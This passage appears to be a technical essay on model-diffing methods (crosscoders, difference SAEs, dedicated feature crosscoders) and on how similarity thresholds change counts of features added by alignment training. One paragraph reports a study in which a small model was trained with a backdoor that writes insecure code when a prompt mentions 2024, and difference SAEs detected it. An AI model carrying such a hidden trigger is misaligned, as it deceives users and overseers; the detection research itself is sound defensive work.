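Unlike a frozen dictionary, this design can learn new directions, but its size is fixed, so a new feature has to take over a dead feature's number or replace an active one. If feature 17 rotates by 90 degrees, the aligned model may have lost the old concept, or the dictionary may have dropped it to make room for a new one. A feature can also rotate just because training continued. A researcher could check this by training the base dictionary on the base model for the same number of extra steps and measuring how far its features rotate.

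The rotation also doesn't measure which tokens activate a feature. A feature that keeps its direction but becomes active on new tokens would have $c_i = 1$, so a researcher would also need to compare when it is active in each model.

### Training on the difference between activations

Crosscoders and ordinary SAEs have to describe everything in the activations, including the large part that alignment training leaves alone. A difference SAE instead takes only

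$$\delta = h^{\text{aligned}} - h^{\text{base}}$$

as its input and tries to reconstruct it.

A difference SAE's advantage over a crosscoder is greatest for small changes. Suppose the base activation has length 10, and the aligned activation adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.5. A crosscoder that ignored the difference could reconstruct both activations as the base activation plus half of the added vector. Its total squared error would be $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$, so learning the difference would remove an error of only about 0.06% of the total squared length, which is about 200. A difference SAE is trained on the added vector alone, so ignoring that vector would leave its entire input unexplained.

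In one experiment on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, researchers compared a BatchTopK crosscoder, an SAE trained on the chat model alone and a difference SAE. The table shows how much of the gap to the chat model's output each one closed in a patching test like the one Minder and colleagues used.

| Dictionary | All features | Only chat-specific features |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 10–20% |
| Chat-model SAE | not given | 10–20% |
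| Difference SAE | 88% | over 40–60% |
| Difference SAE with only 2,304 features | 82% | 37–55% |

The ranges cover two definitions of "chat-specific", a scaling ratio below 0.3 or below 0.6. Both SAEs had many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder. These features were interpretable and active about as often as shared ones, unlike the exclusive features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in crosscoders, which were active very frequently.

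The difference SAE also left less out. Patching in its reconstruction error closed 30% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's error. The version with 2,304 features still did well, so the advantage didn't come only from having more chat-specific features. But the test favours the difference SAE, because it learns to reconstruct exactly the difference between the models.

Difference SAEs have also done well at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write code with a security hole when the prompt mentioned 2024 and safe code when it mentioned 2023. The difference SAE scored 0.40 on a measure of how well its features isolated the backdoor, with no false positives in most conditions, while crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02. The gap held at four layers, whether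 fine-tuning changed all the weights or trained only a small add-on. Backdoors suit difference SAEs especially well, since the two models should differ most when the trigger is present.

The features of a difference SAE are harder to interpret. A feature could represent a new concept in the aligned model or an old one that became stronger. If a concept's strength rises from 0.4 to 1, the difference contains its direction at strength 0.6, just as it would for a new concept with a strength of 0.6. Latent scaling can help distinguish these cases afterwards.

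Rotations are even more confusing. If a feature of length 1 rotates by 60 degrees, the difference between its new and old directions also has length 1, but it is 60 degrees from the new direction and 120 degrees from the old one. The difference SAE would learn a direction that neither model uses for the concept. If the feature's triggers change, the difference SAE could also learn two features pointing in opposite directions, one for tokens where only the aligned model uses the concept and one for tokens where only the base model does.

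A chat-model SAE has the opposite weakness, because it learns the chat model's own directions but can hide new uses of an old feature. If the base model has the same feature at the same strength on 80% of the tokens where the chat model uses it, the scaling ratio is 0.8, and the feature looks shared even though only the chat model uses it on the other 20%.

A dictionary trained at one layer, including a difference SAE, cannot detect a change in how later layers use the same activation. If alignment training does not change a feature for harmful requests but trains later layers to turn it into a refusal, $\delta$ is zero at the earlier layer.

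### Reserving features for each model

Dedicated feature crosscoders keep the crosscoder's joint training but divide the dictionary into three parts before training starts. Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced them mainly for comparing models with different architectures. For a base and an aligned model, the reconstructions are

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{base}\,\cup\,\text{shared}} z_j d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{aligned}} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{aligned}\,\cup\,\text{shared}} z_j d_j^{\text{aligned}}.$$

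A feature reserved for the aligned model is computed only from that model's activations, and its base direction is exactly zero. Because it cannot help reconstruct the base model, training does not push it to become a shared feature.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each of two models. They counted a concept as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also beat a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design, which reserves features for what the models share.

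However, it also generally produced more false positives. Some of the features it labeled exclusive represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. But it makes the method poorly suited to counting what alignment training added, because every false positive raises the count.

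Their main experiment compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One feature reserved for Qwen controlled whether its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one reserved for Llama controlled claims of American superiority. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the first appeared in all five training runs and the second in four. The runs varied the number of reserved features and the random seed, which makes the result more convincing. Narrower features were less stable, and those for Taiwan and Hong Kong each appeared in only two runs.

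Most of the reserved features had no obvious connection to differences in behaviour. To check exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to transfer each feature's direction, and compared how steering with that direction changed each model's output. A feature got the maximum exclusivity score of 5 if the effects were completely different. Features that scored 5 included one for hiking trails in Llama and one for building materials in Qwen. In another case, the original direction made Llama write about floating islands, while the transferred one made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen surely has some representation of islands, so a high score may only mean that the linear map failed to capture it. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly note that a model-exclusive feature is a particular representation, and that the other model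 may still represent the concept in another way.

In preliminary work comparing base and fine-tuned models, they also had trouble with "mirror features", which are similar features that appear on both models' sides. These may be old concepts with different triggers in the two models, as in the simulations by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

A variant called the tied crosscoder addresses this by giving each concept three strengths, one for when both models use it and one for each model alone. On Gemma 2 2B, it produced a feature that was active on refusals in chats, while the feature's base-model counterpart was active on legal and medical disclaimers. The chat model's refusals may therefore partly reuse older kinds of refusal, a connection that a reserved feature would hide.

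In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Strengthening a single feature reserved for the trained model raised its rate of choosing a correct tool by 65 percentage points, as much as strengthening all seven reserved features. A standard crosscoder needed 33 features to reach its best result of 70 points. But it reached 57.5 points with two features, which is too close to 65 to show a clear difference with only 40 prompts per test.

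The reserved features did not contain everything the training had added. When Shportko and colleagues passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, the model chose a correct tool 6.8% of the time on average, up from 0%, although it never produced the required format. Features reserved for the trained model can't affect the base model's reconstruction, so in the dedicated crosscoders some information about tool use must have been in the shared part. Half of the training samples were about tool use, so the decoders may simply have shifted the base model's activations towards patterns common in that text.

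### Weighting a crosscoder towards differences

*Delta-Crosscoder* aims at the small changes from narrow fine-tuning that ordinary crosscoders tend to miss. It calls 20% of the features shared and the other 80% non-shared. Unlike reserved features, the non-shared ones keep a direction in each model. An extra term in the loss makes them predict the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \delta - \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} z_j\big(d_j^{\text{aligned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\rVert^2 .$$

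This method combines the crosscoder's joint reconstruction with the target of a difference SAE. It also adds text where the models are likely to differ. The original model answers half of a set of 200,000 ordinary prompts, the fine-tuned model answers the other half, and both models are then run on all the prompts and answers.

The tests in *Delta-Crosscoder* used ten fine-tuned models, including one taught that cakes should bake at 450°F and one with a hidden preference for cats. A method succeeded on a model if at least one of the features it found could control the new behaviour and was active on relevant text. The new method succeeded on all ten models, the design with reserved shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five, depending on the setting and on which of the paper's two counts is correct.

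The paper uses "false positive" for a model in which a method fails to find the feature, which would give its own method a rate of 0%. This kind of failure is normally called a false negative. False positives in the usual sense were common. For each model, the researchers tested the three non-shared features with the most extreme norms, and in most cases only the top one had a systematic effect. Three features are still few enough to check, so the method is useful for finding the cause of a known change, but the number of features it lists is not a good count of what changed.

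A feature that stands out may not be new either. Adding the cake feature to the original model made it agree that bakers recommend 450°F, and adding the main feature for emergent misalignment produced harmful answers in models without the harmful training. The original models could therefore already respond to these directions.

### Whether reserved features fill up without a difference

Counting active reserved features is likely to be a poor way to measure how much two models differ, because these features can become active even when the models are identical. Suppose two identical models have ten equally common concepts, but the crosscoder has room for only six shared features and two reserved for each model. It can represent at most eight concepts in each model. If the shared features represent concepts 1 to 6, the reserved features might represent 7 and 8 in both models, which would produce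 mirror features. They might instead represent 7 and 8 in one model and 9 and 10 in the other, which would look like four real differences. The reconstruction error is the same either way, so training doesn't favor the mirrored version.

Real dictionaries probably miss many of a model's concepts, so the same choice arises for them. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used an extra loss term that revives dead features by training them on whatever the active ones fail to reconstruct. This helps avoid wasted features, but it also pushes the reserved ones to represent something.

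The results on real models fit this explanation. Each model had 6,553 features reserved for it, of which 90.5% were active for Qwen and 79.0% for Llama. Both sets included features for hacking, sexual content, violence and attempts to bypass safety training, even though the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that many of these are false positives, or that the models implement the same behaviour differently.

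*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applied the same design to two image models, DINO and CLIP, using small groups of features called blocks. It reserved 2,048 blocks for each model and shared another 4,096, and only one of the 8,192 was dead. It then compared when these blocks were active with when blocks from dictionaries trained separately on each model were active, and matched them on that basis. Of the blocks in the separate CLIP dictionary that had a match, 5% matched a block reserved for DINO. These DINO blocks are active on similar inputs to their CLIP matches, so they probably do not represent something unique to DINO.

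Neither experiment tests what happens when there is no difference to find, because the models in both were different. *Delta-Crosscoder* includes a control that does, using two identical models. Every non-shared feature had directions of almost equal length in both copies, but this doesn't show that reserved features would stay empty. Non-shared features in a Delta-Crosscoder can have equal directions in both models, and the extra loss term rewards equal directions when the activations are identical. A reserved feature has no direction in the other model, so it can't become shared however similar the models are.

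A direct test would be to train a dedicated feature crosscoder on two copies of the base model, using the same text, dictionary size and number of reserved features as in the main comparison. Every active reserved feature would be a false positive. If 85% of the reserved features were active in this control and 90% in the comparison with the aligned model, almost all the features that alignment appeared to add could come from the design of the crosscoder.

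## How thresholds change the count of new features

Most counts of new features depend on a threshold, although reserved crosscoder features are exclusive to one model by design. Studies that match separate dictionaries usually use a cosine similarity of 0.7, while crosscoder studies choose a cut-off for the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions. Changing either threshold can make the count several times larger or smaller, even with the same models and dictionaries.

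### What could justify a cut-off

Studies usually choose 0.7 because earlier studies did. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from previous work, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also requires a decoder cosine above 0.7 when it compares crosscoders from different seeds. A shared cut-off makes results easier to compare only when the dictionaries are similar. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries match less well. A cut-off of 0.7 therefore excludes more features from a larger dictionary, for reasons unrelated to alignment training.

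Cosines also depend on the units of the activations. Many training procedures rescale activations first, which changes the cosines if each entry is rescaled by a different amount. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but dividing the first entry of each by 10 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* specifies that its cosines use the original activation units.

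A gap in the similarity scores would better justify a cut-off. Suppose true counterparts have similarities around 0.9 and unrelated features around 0.3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7 then gives almost the same count, with fewer than one error in 10,000 features. But if the two groups centre on 0.75 and 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.12, they overlap. A cut-off of 0.6 then misclassifies about 11% of each group, and a cut-off of 0.7 excludes 34% of the true counterparts.

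Data that fall into two groups don't always justify a cut-off between them. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappeared across seeds. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. But they counted a feature as reappearing only if its cosine similarity reached 0.7, so this pattern can't show that 0.7 is the right value.

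A clear gap between groups of norms can also be misleading. The norms in an L1 crosscoder form three groups, which look like base-only, shared and aligned-only features. Minder and colleagues showed that this pattern is an artefact of the L1 loss. On Gemma 2 2B, a cut-off placed between the groups would give a stable count of new features, but most of them would not actually be new.

A very low cut-off is enough to rule out chance matches. The highest cosine between one direction and $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$. For 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, this formula gives 0.16, slightly above the typical maximum of 0.15. Among the billion or so pairs between two such dictionaries, the highest cosine would be only about 0.23. But real features are concentrated in the parts of the activation space that the model uses, and features for related topics may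 point in similar directions, so two different features can easily have a cosine above 0.25.

A cut-off is most meaningful when it is chosen by what it predicts. For image models, Li fitted cut-offs of 0.96 for decoder cosine and 0.71 for encoder cosine to predict which pairs of features have nearly the same effect when ablated. The cut-offs were fitted in one setting and were wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in each of three others.

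Li still had to choose arbitrarily how close the two effects should be. If two features have the same strength and a decoder cosine of $c$, the error at the layer is $2-2c$.

| Maximum error | Minimum decoder cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 (the limit Li chose) | 0.875 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 |

A cosine cut-off of 0.7 accepts pairs of features whose contributions differ by up to 77% of the size of the first contribution ($\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$). The error limit is easier to interpret than a cosine.

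### A sweep of thresholds

Since no single cut-off is clearly right, it makes sense to repeat the count at several. The match rates in this example are invented. The last column is the base–aligned match rate divided by the same-model match rate, the same correction used earlier for features that fail to match by chance.

| Threshold | Largest angle | Same-model matches | Base–aligned matches | New, raw | New, after division |
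|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 60% | 57% | 43% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 42% | 35% | 65% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 25% | 12% | 88% | 52% |

The raw share of new features doubles as the threshold rises, largely because fewer features match even when the model is unchanged. Division corrects for this, but the corrected share still rises tenfold. Depending on the threshold, a reader could conclude from the same two dictionaries that alignment training added almost nothing or that it replaced half of the model's features.

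One likely reason is that small rotations count as new features under a strict threshold. Suppose two training runs on an unchanged model produce slightly different versions of a feature, with a cosine of 0.95. Alignment training then rotates the feature by an angle $\theta$. In a high-dimensional space, these two shifts will usually be at right angles, so the cosines multiply and the final similarity is about $0.95\cos\theta$. The largest rotation that still counts as a match is 58 degrees at a threshold of 0.5, 43 degrees at 0.7 and only 19 degrees at 0.9. Dividing by the control count can't remove this effect, because the unrotated feature in the control matches at all three thresholds.

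Reblitz-Richardson found that directions for moral content rotated by about 40 degrees during fine-tuning. A feature that rotated that far would count as shared at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 but as new at 0.9, even though the base model already represented the concept.

Strict thresholds also make the corrected figure less certain, because it depends on fewer features. At 0.9, only 25% of features match in the control, and it is unknown whether the other 75% changed. The true share of changed features could be anywhere from 13% (the drop in the match rate) to 88% (the raw share). At 0.5, the range is 3% to 43%.

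A lenient threshold has a different problem, which is that a changed feature may match some other feature. Let $m$ be the base–aligned match rate, $s$ the same-model match rate and $f$ the chance of such a false match. The share of unchanged features is then

$$u = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

instead of $m/s$. If $f$ is 0.3 at a threshold of 0.5, then $u = 0.27/0.30 = 0.90$, so the share of changed features is 10%, twice the figure in the table.

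The pairing rule also matters more at lenient thresholds. If two features both have a cosine of at least $\tau$ with the same partner, their cosine with each other must be at least $2\tau^2-1$. At 0.9 this is 0.62, so only features that resemble each other can match the same partner. At 0.7 it is about zero, so two perpendicular features can. Nearest-neighbour pairing would count both as shared, while under a one-to-one rule one of them would need a different match. In practice, the difference can be small. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule, the sets of matched features had an intersection over union of 0.978.

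### Whether the pruning results survive a sweep

The threshold can change how methods of modifying a model rank, as well as how many features count as new. Suppose one method rotates every feature by 30 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.87, while another leaves half the features alone and destroys the rest. At a threshold of 0.7, the first method preserves all the features and the second preserves half. At 0.9, the first preserves none and the second still preserves half.

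*How Pruning Reshapes Features* compares two pruning methods, which set a share of a model's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers the size of the activations that each weight multiplies. The study paired features using three rules (one-way nearest neighbour, mutual nearest neighbour and greedy) at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, but it reports survival rates only for mutual nearest neighbours at a threshold of 0.7.

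| Model and share of weights removed | Features surviving magnitude pruning | Features surviving Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 73% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% | 1% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51% | 71% |

Wanda preserved more features in every case. The gap for Gemma 2 2B is large enough that it would probably remain if the threshold changed modestly. The smaller gaps could shrink or reverse, and the published figures aren't enough to tell whether they would.

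Other results also support the paper's main finding, that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15% of the most common fifth did. The paper also reports predictions of survival based on how often a feature was active and how many weights had been removed. Features that were active more often were less likely to survive at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The predictions had an AUC of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81 respectively, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

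A finding can hold at every threshold and still be an artefact. The paper suggests that common features depend on weights that many features share, and are therefore more vulnerable to pruning. The shared seed is another possible explanation. The dictionaries for the original and pruned models started from the same random directions, and a rare feature gets fewer updates during training, so it may stay closer to its starting direction in both. This could also explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite pattern across different seeds, where the unstable features tended to be the rare ones.

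The seeds also cause a problem for the baseline. Dividing the 50% to 80% match rate for lightly pruned models by the 2.8% average rate for different seeds on one model would imply that 1,800% to 2,900% of the features were unchanged. A result above 100% is a sign that the control differs from the main comparison in something other than the model.

To test whether well-matched features matter more to the model's output, the paper also removed the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features one at a time. The average effects of the two groups differed by at most 1.2%, and the paper concludes that a high cosine doesn't predict a feature's importance. This is weak evidence, though, because the test replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which left 36% to 41% of the variance unexplained in the unpruned models. Most of the measured change probably came from this reconstruction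 error, which would be nearly the same whichever feature was removed.

### Crosscoder cut-offs on one scale

Crosscoder studies apply thresholds to decoder norms, but they don't all use the same formula. A simple common scale is the ratio $r$ of the smaller norm to the larger, which is 0 for a feature fully exclusive to one model and 1 for a feature with equal norms in both.

Minder and colleagues use the relative norm difference, $\Delta$. For a feature with a longer aligned direction, $r = 2(1-\Delta)$, so a cut-off of $\Delta > 0.9$ means $r < 0.2$. Jiralerspong and Bricken and *Delta-Crosscoder* instead use the norm share, one model's norm divided by the sum of both. If $R$ is the share of the model with the longer direction, then

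$$r = \frac{1-R}{R},$$

so a cut-off of $R > 0.8$ means $r < 0.25$.

The two measures are easy to confuse because they have similar names and because Minder and colleagues and *Delta-Crosscoder* both credit theirs to the original crosscoder paper by Lindsey and colleagues. At a value of 0.9, the smaller norm is 20% of the larger on the first measure and 11% on the second.

Two other studies use looser cut-offs. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a small ordinary ("dense") model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) uses crosscoders to study how the language of parliamentary debates changed over two centuries.

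| Study | Rule for an exclusive feature | Smaller norm ÷ larger norm |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Relative norm difference above 0.9 | Below 0.20 |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Largest norm at least 4 times the second largest | At most 0.25 |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Relative norm difference above 0.7 | Below 0.60 |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, standard crosscoder | The 500 most extreme features for each model | Median 0.13 for Llama, 0.21 for Qwen |

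*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* fits separate cut-offs for each run, so it has no single value to compare.

If a feature's norm is 1 in the aligned model and 0.5 in the base model, its relative norm difference is 0.75. Chaudhari and colleagues would call this feature exclusive to the aligned model, Bhatia and colleagues would call it shared, and Minder and colleagues would put it in neither group. But feature 70149, the one for harmful requests, counts as exclusive under all three rules because its aligned norm is about 7.8 times its base norm. Bhatia and colleagues also repeat their classification with minimum ratios of 2, 3, 6 and 8, and feature 70149 would fail only at 8.

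Taking a fixed number of extreme features can also be lenient. The median for Qwen is 0.21, so more than half of its 500 most exclusive features would fail Minder and colleagues' cut-off.

Chaudhari and colleagues counted 3,226 features exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 18,940 shared. The features did not separate clearly into three groups, so a stricter cut-off could give quite different counts. Some of the shared features had opposite directions in the two models. Because these models were trained from separate random starts and have no common coordinate system, the opposite directions are weak evidence about whether the features are really shared. Opposite directions would be strange between a base model and its aligned version.

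A difference in overall scale can bias the count too. Minder and colleagues note that activations tend to have larger norms in the chat model than in the base model. Suppose this makes every feature's norm in the aligned model 1.5 times as large. A feature that would otherwise have a norm of 1 in the aligned model and 0.25 in the base model now has a ratio of $0.25/1.5 \approx 0.17$, so it counts as aligned-only at a cut-off of 0.2. A feature that would otherwise have a norm of 1 in the base model and 0.15 in the aligned model now has a ratio of 0.225, so it no longer counts as base-only. Bhatia and colleagues reduce this problem by putting each group's activations on the same scale before training.

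### Cut-offs from shuffled activations

Instead of using a fixed value, a researcher can estimate which similarities would occur by chance, as Pendse and colleagues did for brain networks. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* sets its cut-off this way when it compares dictionaries trained on Reddit posts:

1. It runs both dictionaries on the same posts and computes the cosine between the strengths of every two features across those posts.
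2. It shuffles the strengths of each feature in the second dictionary across the posts, which removes any real relationship between the features.
3. It matches the shuffled features with the Hungarian algorithm and records the similarity of each pair.
4. It repeats the shuffling many times and sets the cut-off at a high quantile of the recorded similarities.

With the 95% quantile, for example, only 5% of the shuffled pairs would pass. The study used the procedure to check whether other methods find the same topics as its SAE. It first compared the SAE's 128 features with clusters from k-means, a standard clustering method. Of these features, 83 had a one-to-one match, 39 were part of a split or merge, and 6 had no match. With principal component analysis, the figures were 76, 42 and 10.

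For two SAEs, a cut-off like this is likely to be very lenient. If two features are active on shares $p$ and $q$ of the posts, always at the same strength, their expected cosine after shuffling is $\sqrt{pq}$. The study's main SAE allowed 4 of its 128 features per post, so an average feature was active on about 3% of posts, and two such features would have an expected cosine of about 0.03. The cut-off would be higher than this because the Hungarian algorithm selects the best pairs and some features are more common, but a pair with only a modest overlap could still pass.

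Features from language models are often even rarer. Two features each active on 0.4% of tokens have an expected cosine of 0.004 after shuffling, so with enough text almost any real overlap would be significant. A single cut-off for the whole dictionary also treats common and rare features differently. Two unrelated features each active on 20% of tokens would have a cosine of about 0.2 by chance, which could be enough to pass. Shuffling each pair separately would give each pair its own cut-off. Shuffling whole documents would also be better than shuffling single tokens, because neighbouring tokens tend to activate the same features.

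Shuffled activations show how similar two unrelated features can look, while the same-model control shows how similar two versions of one feature usually look. A similarity well above the shuffled baseline but well below the same-model control suggests that the features are related but not the same. A rotation, a split or a merge could each cause this.

### Null crosscoders

A crosscoder can have this kind of control too. Bhatia and colleagues study one language model at a time, and their crosscoder has a decoder for each language or historical period instead of each model. Each training example combines sentences from all the languages or periods, matched for length and broad topic. To find out how many exclusive features appear when there is no systematic difference, they also train a null crosscoder. It has the same size and training procedure, but the sentence in each position can come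 from any of the languages or periods.

Under the paper's rule, the split into shared and exclusive features is valid only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many exclusive features as the null one and also meets a minimum for feature coverage. The paper doesn't give the counts. Passing the test is a fairly weak guarantee, because half of the apparent differences could be false if the real crosscoder has exactly twice as many exclusive features as the null one.

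It would be more informative to compare the two counts at several cut-offs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Minimum ratio of norms | Exclusive features, real | Exclusive features, null | Possible share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| 8 | 300 | 15 | 5% |

A researcher could then choose the ratio based on how many false positives they can tolerate. They might accept 20% in a safety audit but would need a lower figure to estimate how much alignment training added.

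The same shuffling would not work well for a base model and its aligned version. The obvious equivalent is to swap the two models' activations on a random half of the tokens. Suppose only the aligned model has a certain feature. In the real data, the crosscoder can represent it with one aligned-only feature. After the swap, the feature appears in the first position on half of its tokens and in the second position on the rest, so the best solution is two exclusive features, one for each position. Real differences between the models could therefore give the null crosscoder twice as many exclusive features as the real one.

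Two identical copies of the base model avoid this problem, but they make the test too easy for a standard crosscoder. A better control might be a copy of the base model trained further on ordinary pretraining text, for about as long as the alignment training lasted. Its weights would change without any alignment training, so comparing it with the original base model would show how many exclusive features to expect from further training alone.

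### What a study should report

A study that matches separate dictionaries should show the full distribution of similarities for both the base–aligned comparison and the same-model control. Readers could then count the new features at any threshold and see where the two distributions differ. A difference mainly at high similarities suggests small rotations, while one that extends to low similarities suggests that some features have no close counterpart. A table of match rates at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 is a reasonable minimum. The control should use the same text, dictionary size, sparsity and pairing rule as the main comparison, and the two dictionaries in each pair should have different seeds.

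A crosscoder study should show the distribution of norm ratios and repeat its count of new features at several cut-offs. It should also state its formula for the ratio and whether it put the two models' activations on the same scale.

For an individual feature, the cosine similarity is more useful than a label of "new" or "shared". If a researcher searched ten base dictionaries for a counterpart of feature 70149 and the best cosine in each was around 0.65, the feature would count as new at the usual threshold, but the base model probably had something closely related. If the best cosine was never above 0.2, the base model would be much more likely to have had no similar direction.

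## What it means for alignment training to add a feature

A feature in the aligned model with no match in the base model may be new, or it may be an old feature that alignment training changed too much to pass the matching test. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating the claim that a feature exists in only one model as a hypothesis. To test this hypothesis, researchers must first decide which kinds of change count as adding a feature.

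### Five kinds of change

Alignment training can change a feature's direction $d$, its strength $z$ on each token, or the later layers that turn the activation into an output. This gives five cases. The examples are for a feature that responds to harmful requests.

| Change | Example | Measurement that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| New direction | The base model never uses the direction for anything | Base activations, on varied text, lie no further along it than along random directions |
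| Rotated direction | Both models respond to the same requests, but in different directions | High activation similarity, low decoder cosine |
| Changed strength or frequency | The aligned model responds more strongly, or to milder requests too | Average strength, and share of tokens where the feature is active |
| Changed trigger | The base model uses the direction for news about violence, the aligned model for requests | High decoder cosine, low activation similarity |
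| Changed use by later layers | The feature itself is the same, but now leads to a refusal | The same intervention has different effects in the two models |

A new direction is the clearest case of an added feature, but it is also the hardest to establish, because that means showing that the base model doesn't use the direction on any input. For example, the base model might use it only on court reports, and a test without court reports would miss this.

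A change in how often a feature activates and a change in what activates it differ only by degree. A feature for bomb-making requests activates more often if it also starts to respond to questions about fireworks, whereas a feature for news reports has a new trigger if it starts to respond to requests instead.

A dictionary at one layer can't detect a change in later layers, so a researcher could instead add $d$ at the same strength to both models and compare how often each refuses.

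### The five changes and feature 70149

The Gemma crosscoder provides some evidence about each change for feature 70149. On tokens where the feature is active, its direction is about 22% as strong in the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model as in its reconstruction of the chat model. Suppose the base model has an older version of the feature on the same tokens, with $k$ times the strength and at an angle $\theta$ to the aligned direction. Latent scaling then gives a ratio of

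$$\nu = k\cos\theta .$$

A ratio of 0.22 could mean a 77-degree rotation at full strength, no rotation at 22% strength, or a 60-degree rotation at 44% strength. It could also come from overlap with unrelated base features, in which case the direction may be new.

The base model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests could help separate these explanations. Barez and colleagues describe a similar calculation for refusals,

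$$r = \mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{refuse}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{comply}],$$

where $h$ is the activation and each average covers prompts of one kind. For the base model, a researcher would subtract the average over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. A short difference pointing along feature 70149 would suggest that the base model already had a weak version of it. A long difference pointing elsewhere would suggest a rotation, or a different way of representing the same requests. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson's cosine of 0.155 between the base and aligned directions corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees, so a weak version of the same direction seems less likely there.

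The ratio can't detect a changed trigger. The lack of a shared feature with nearly the same direction is some evidence that the trigger hasn't changed, but projecting the base model's activations on ordinary web pages onto the feature's direction would test this more directly.

It's also unclear whether the later layers changed. Adding the feature made the chat model reluctant to explain how to make cheese, but this experiment did not involve the base model. If adding the feature to the base model also made it reluctant, its later layers could already turn the direction into something like a refusal. If not, alignment training probably changed those layers as well.

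Feature 70149 is therefore a good candidate for a new direction, but the numbers are also consistent with a merger of several older features for particular harms.

### From "unmatched" to "added"

The argument that alignment training added an unmatched feature has four premises:

1. The aligned model really has the feature.
2. If the base model had a counterpart, the comparison would have found it.
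3. If the base model has no counterpart, it does not represent the same thing in another form.
4. Alignment training caused the difference.

**The aligned model has the feature.** A dictionary element may be an accident of one training run, and the model may not use it. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a feature for confessing past faults that appears only in a fine-tuned model. Finding this feature does not show that the model uses it to produce confessions. A researcher can answer this objection by showing that the feature reappears across seeds and that removing it changes the model's behaviour. Removal is more informative than amplification here because a large push in a direction can change the output even if the model rarely uses that direction.

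We can say that alignment training added a feature only if the comparison would have found a counterpart in the base model had one existed. More than half of the features in a large dictionary can fail to match even when the model is unchanged. Crosscoders avoid this problem, but their decoder norms can mislead because, as *Delta-Crosscoder* points out, standard crosscoders do not enforce exclusivity during training. Latent scaling is the best way to address this, although it covers only the tokens where the aligned feature is active.

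Alignment training adds a feature only if the base model does not already represent the same thing in another form. For example, the base model could represent harmful requests through several features at once, or through one whose direction changed during training. Barez and colleagues write that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that the two models represent differently. One possible test is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from base activations when the aligned feature is active. If the probe fails, the base model probably lacks the information in any simple form at that layer. If it succeeds, the base model has the information but may not use it, since the probe can combine directions that the model never combines.

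This disagreement is partly about what "added a feature" means. If alignment training merges features for bombs, poisons and fraud into one, the base model already had the information, but later layers can now read it from a single new direction. Researchers who claim that alignment training added a feature should specify whether they mean new information or a new direction.

A feature difference between the base and aligned models could have causes other than alignment training. Further training on ordinary text would also change some features, and the chat format could affect the two models differently because it is rare in the base model's training data. A researcher could use continued pretraining as a control and check when during alignment training the feature appears. Applying several training methods to the same starting model would also show which changes are specific to one method.

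### Six preference-optimisation methods

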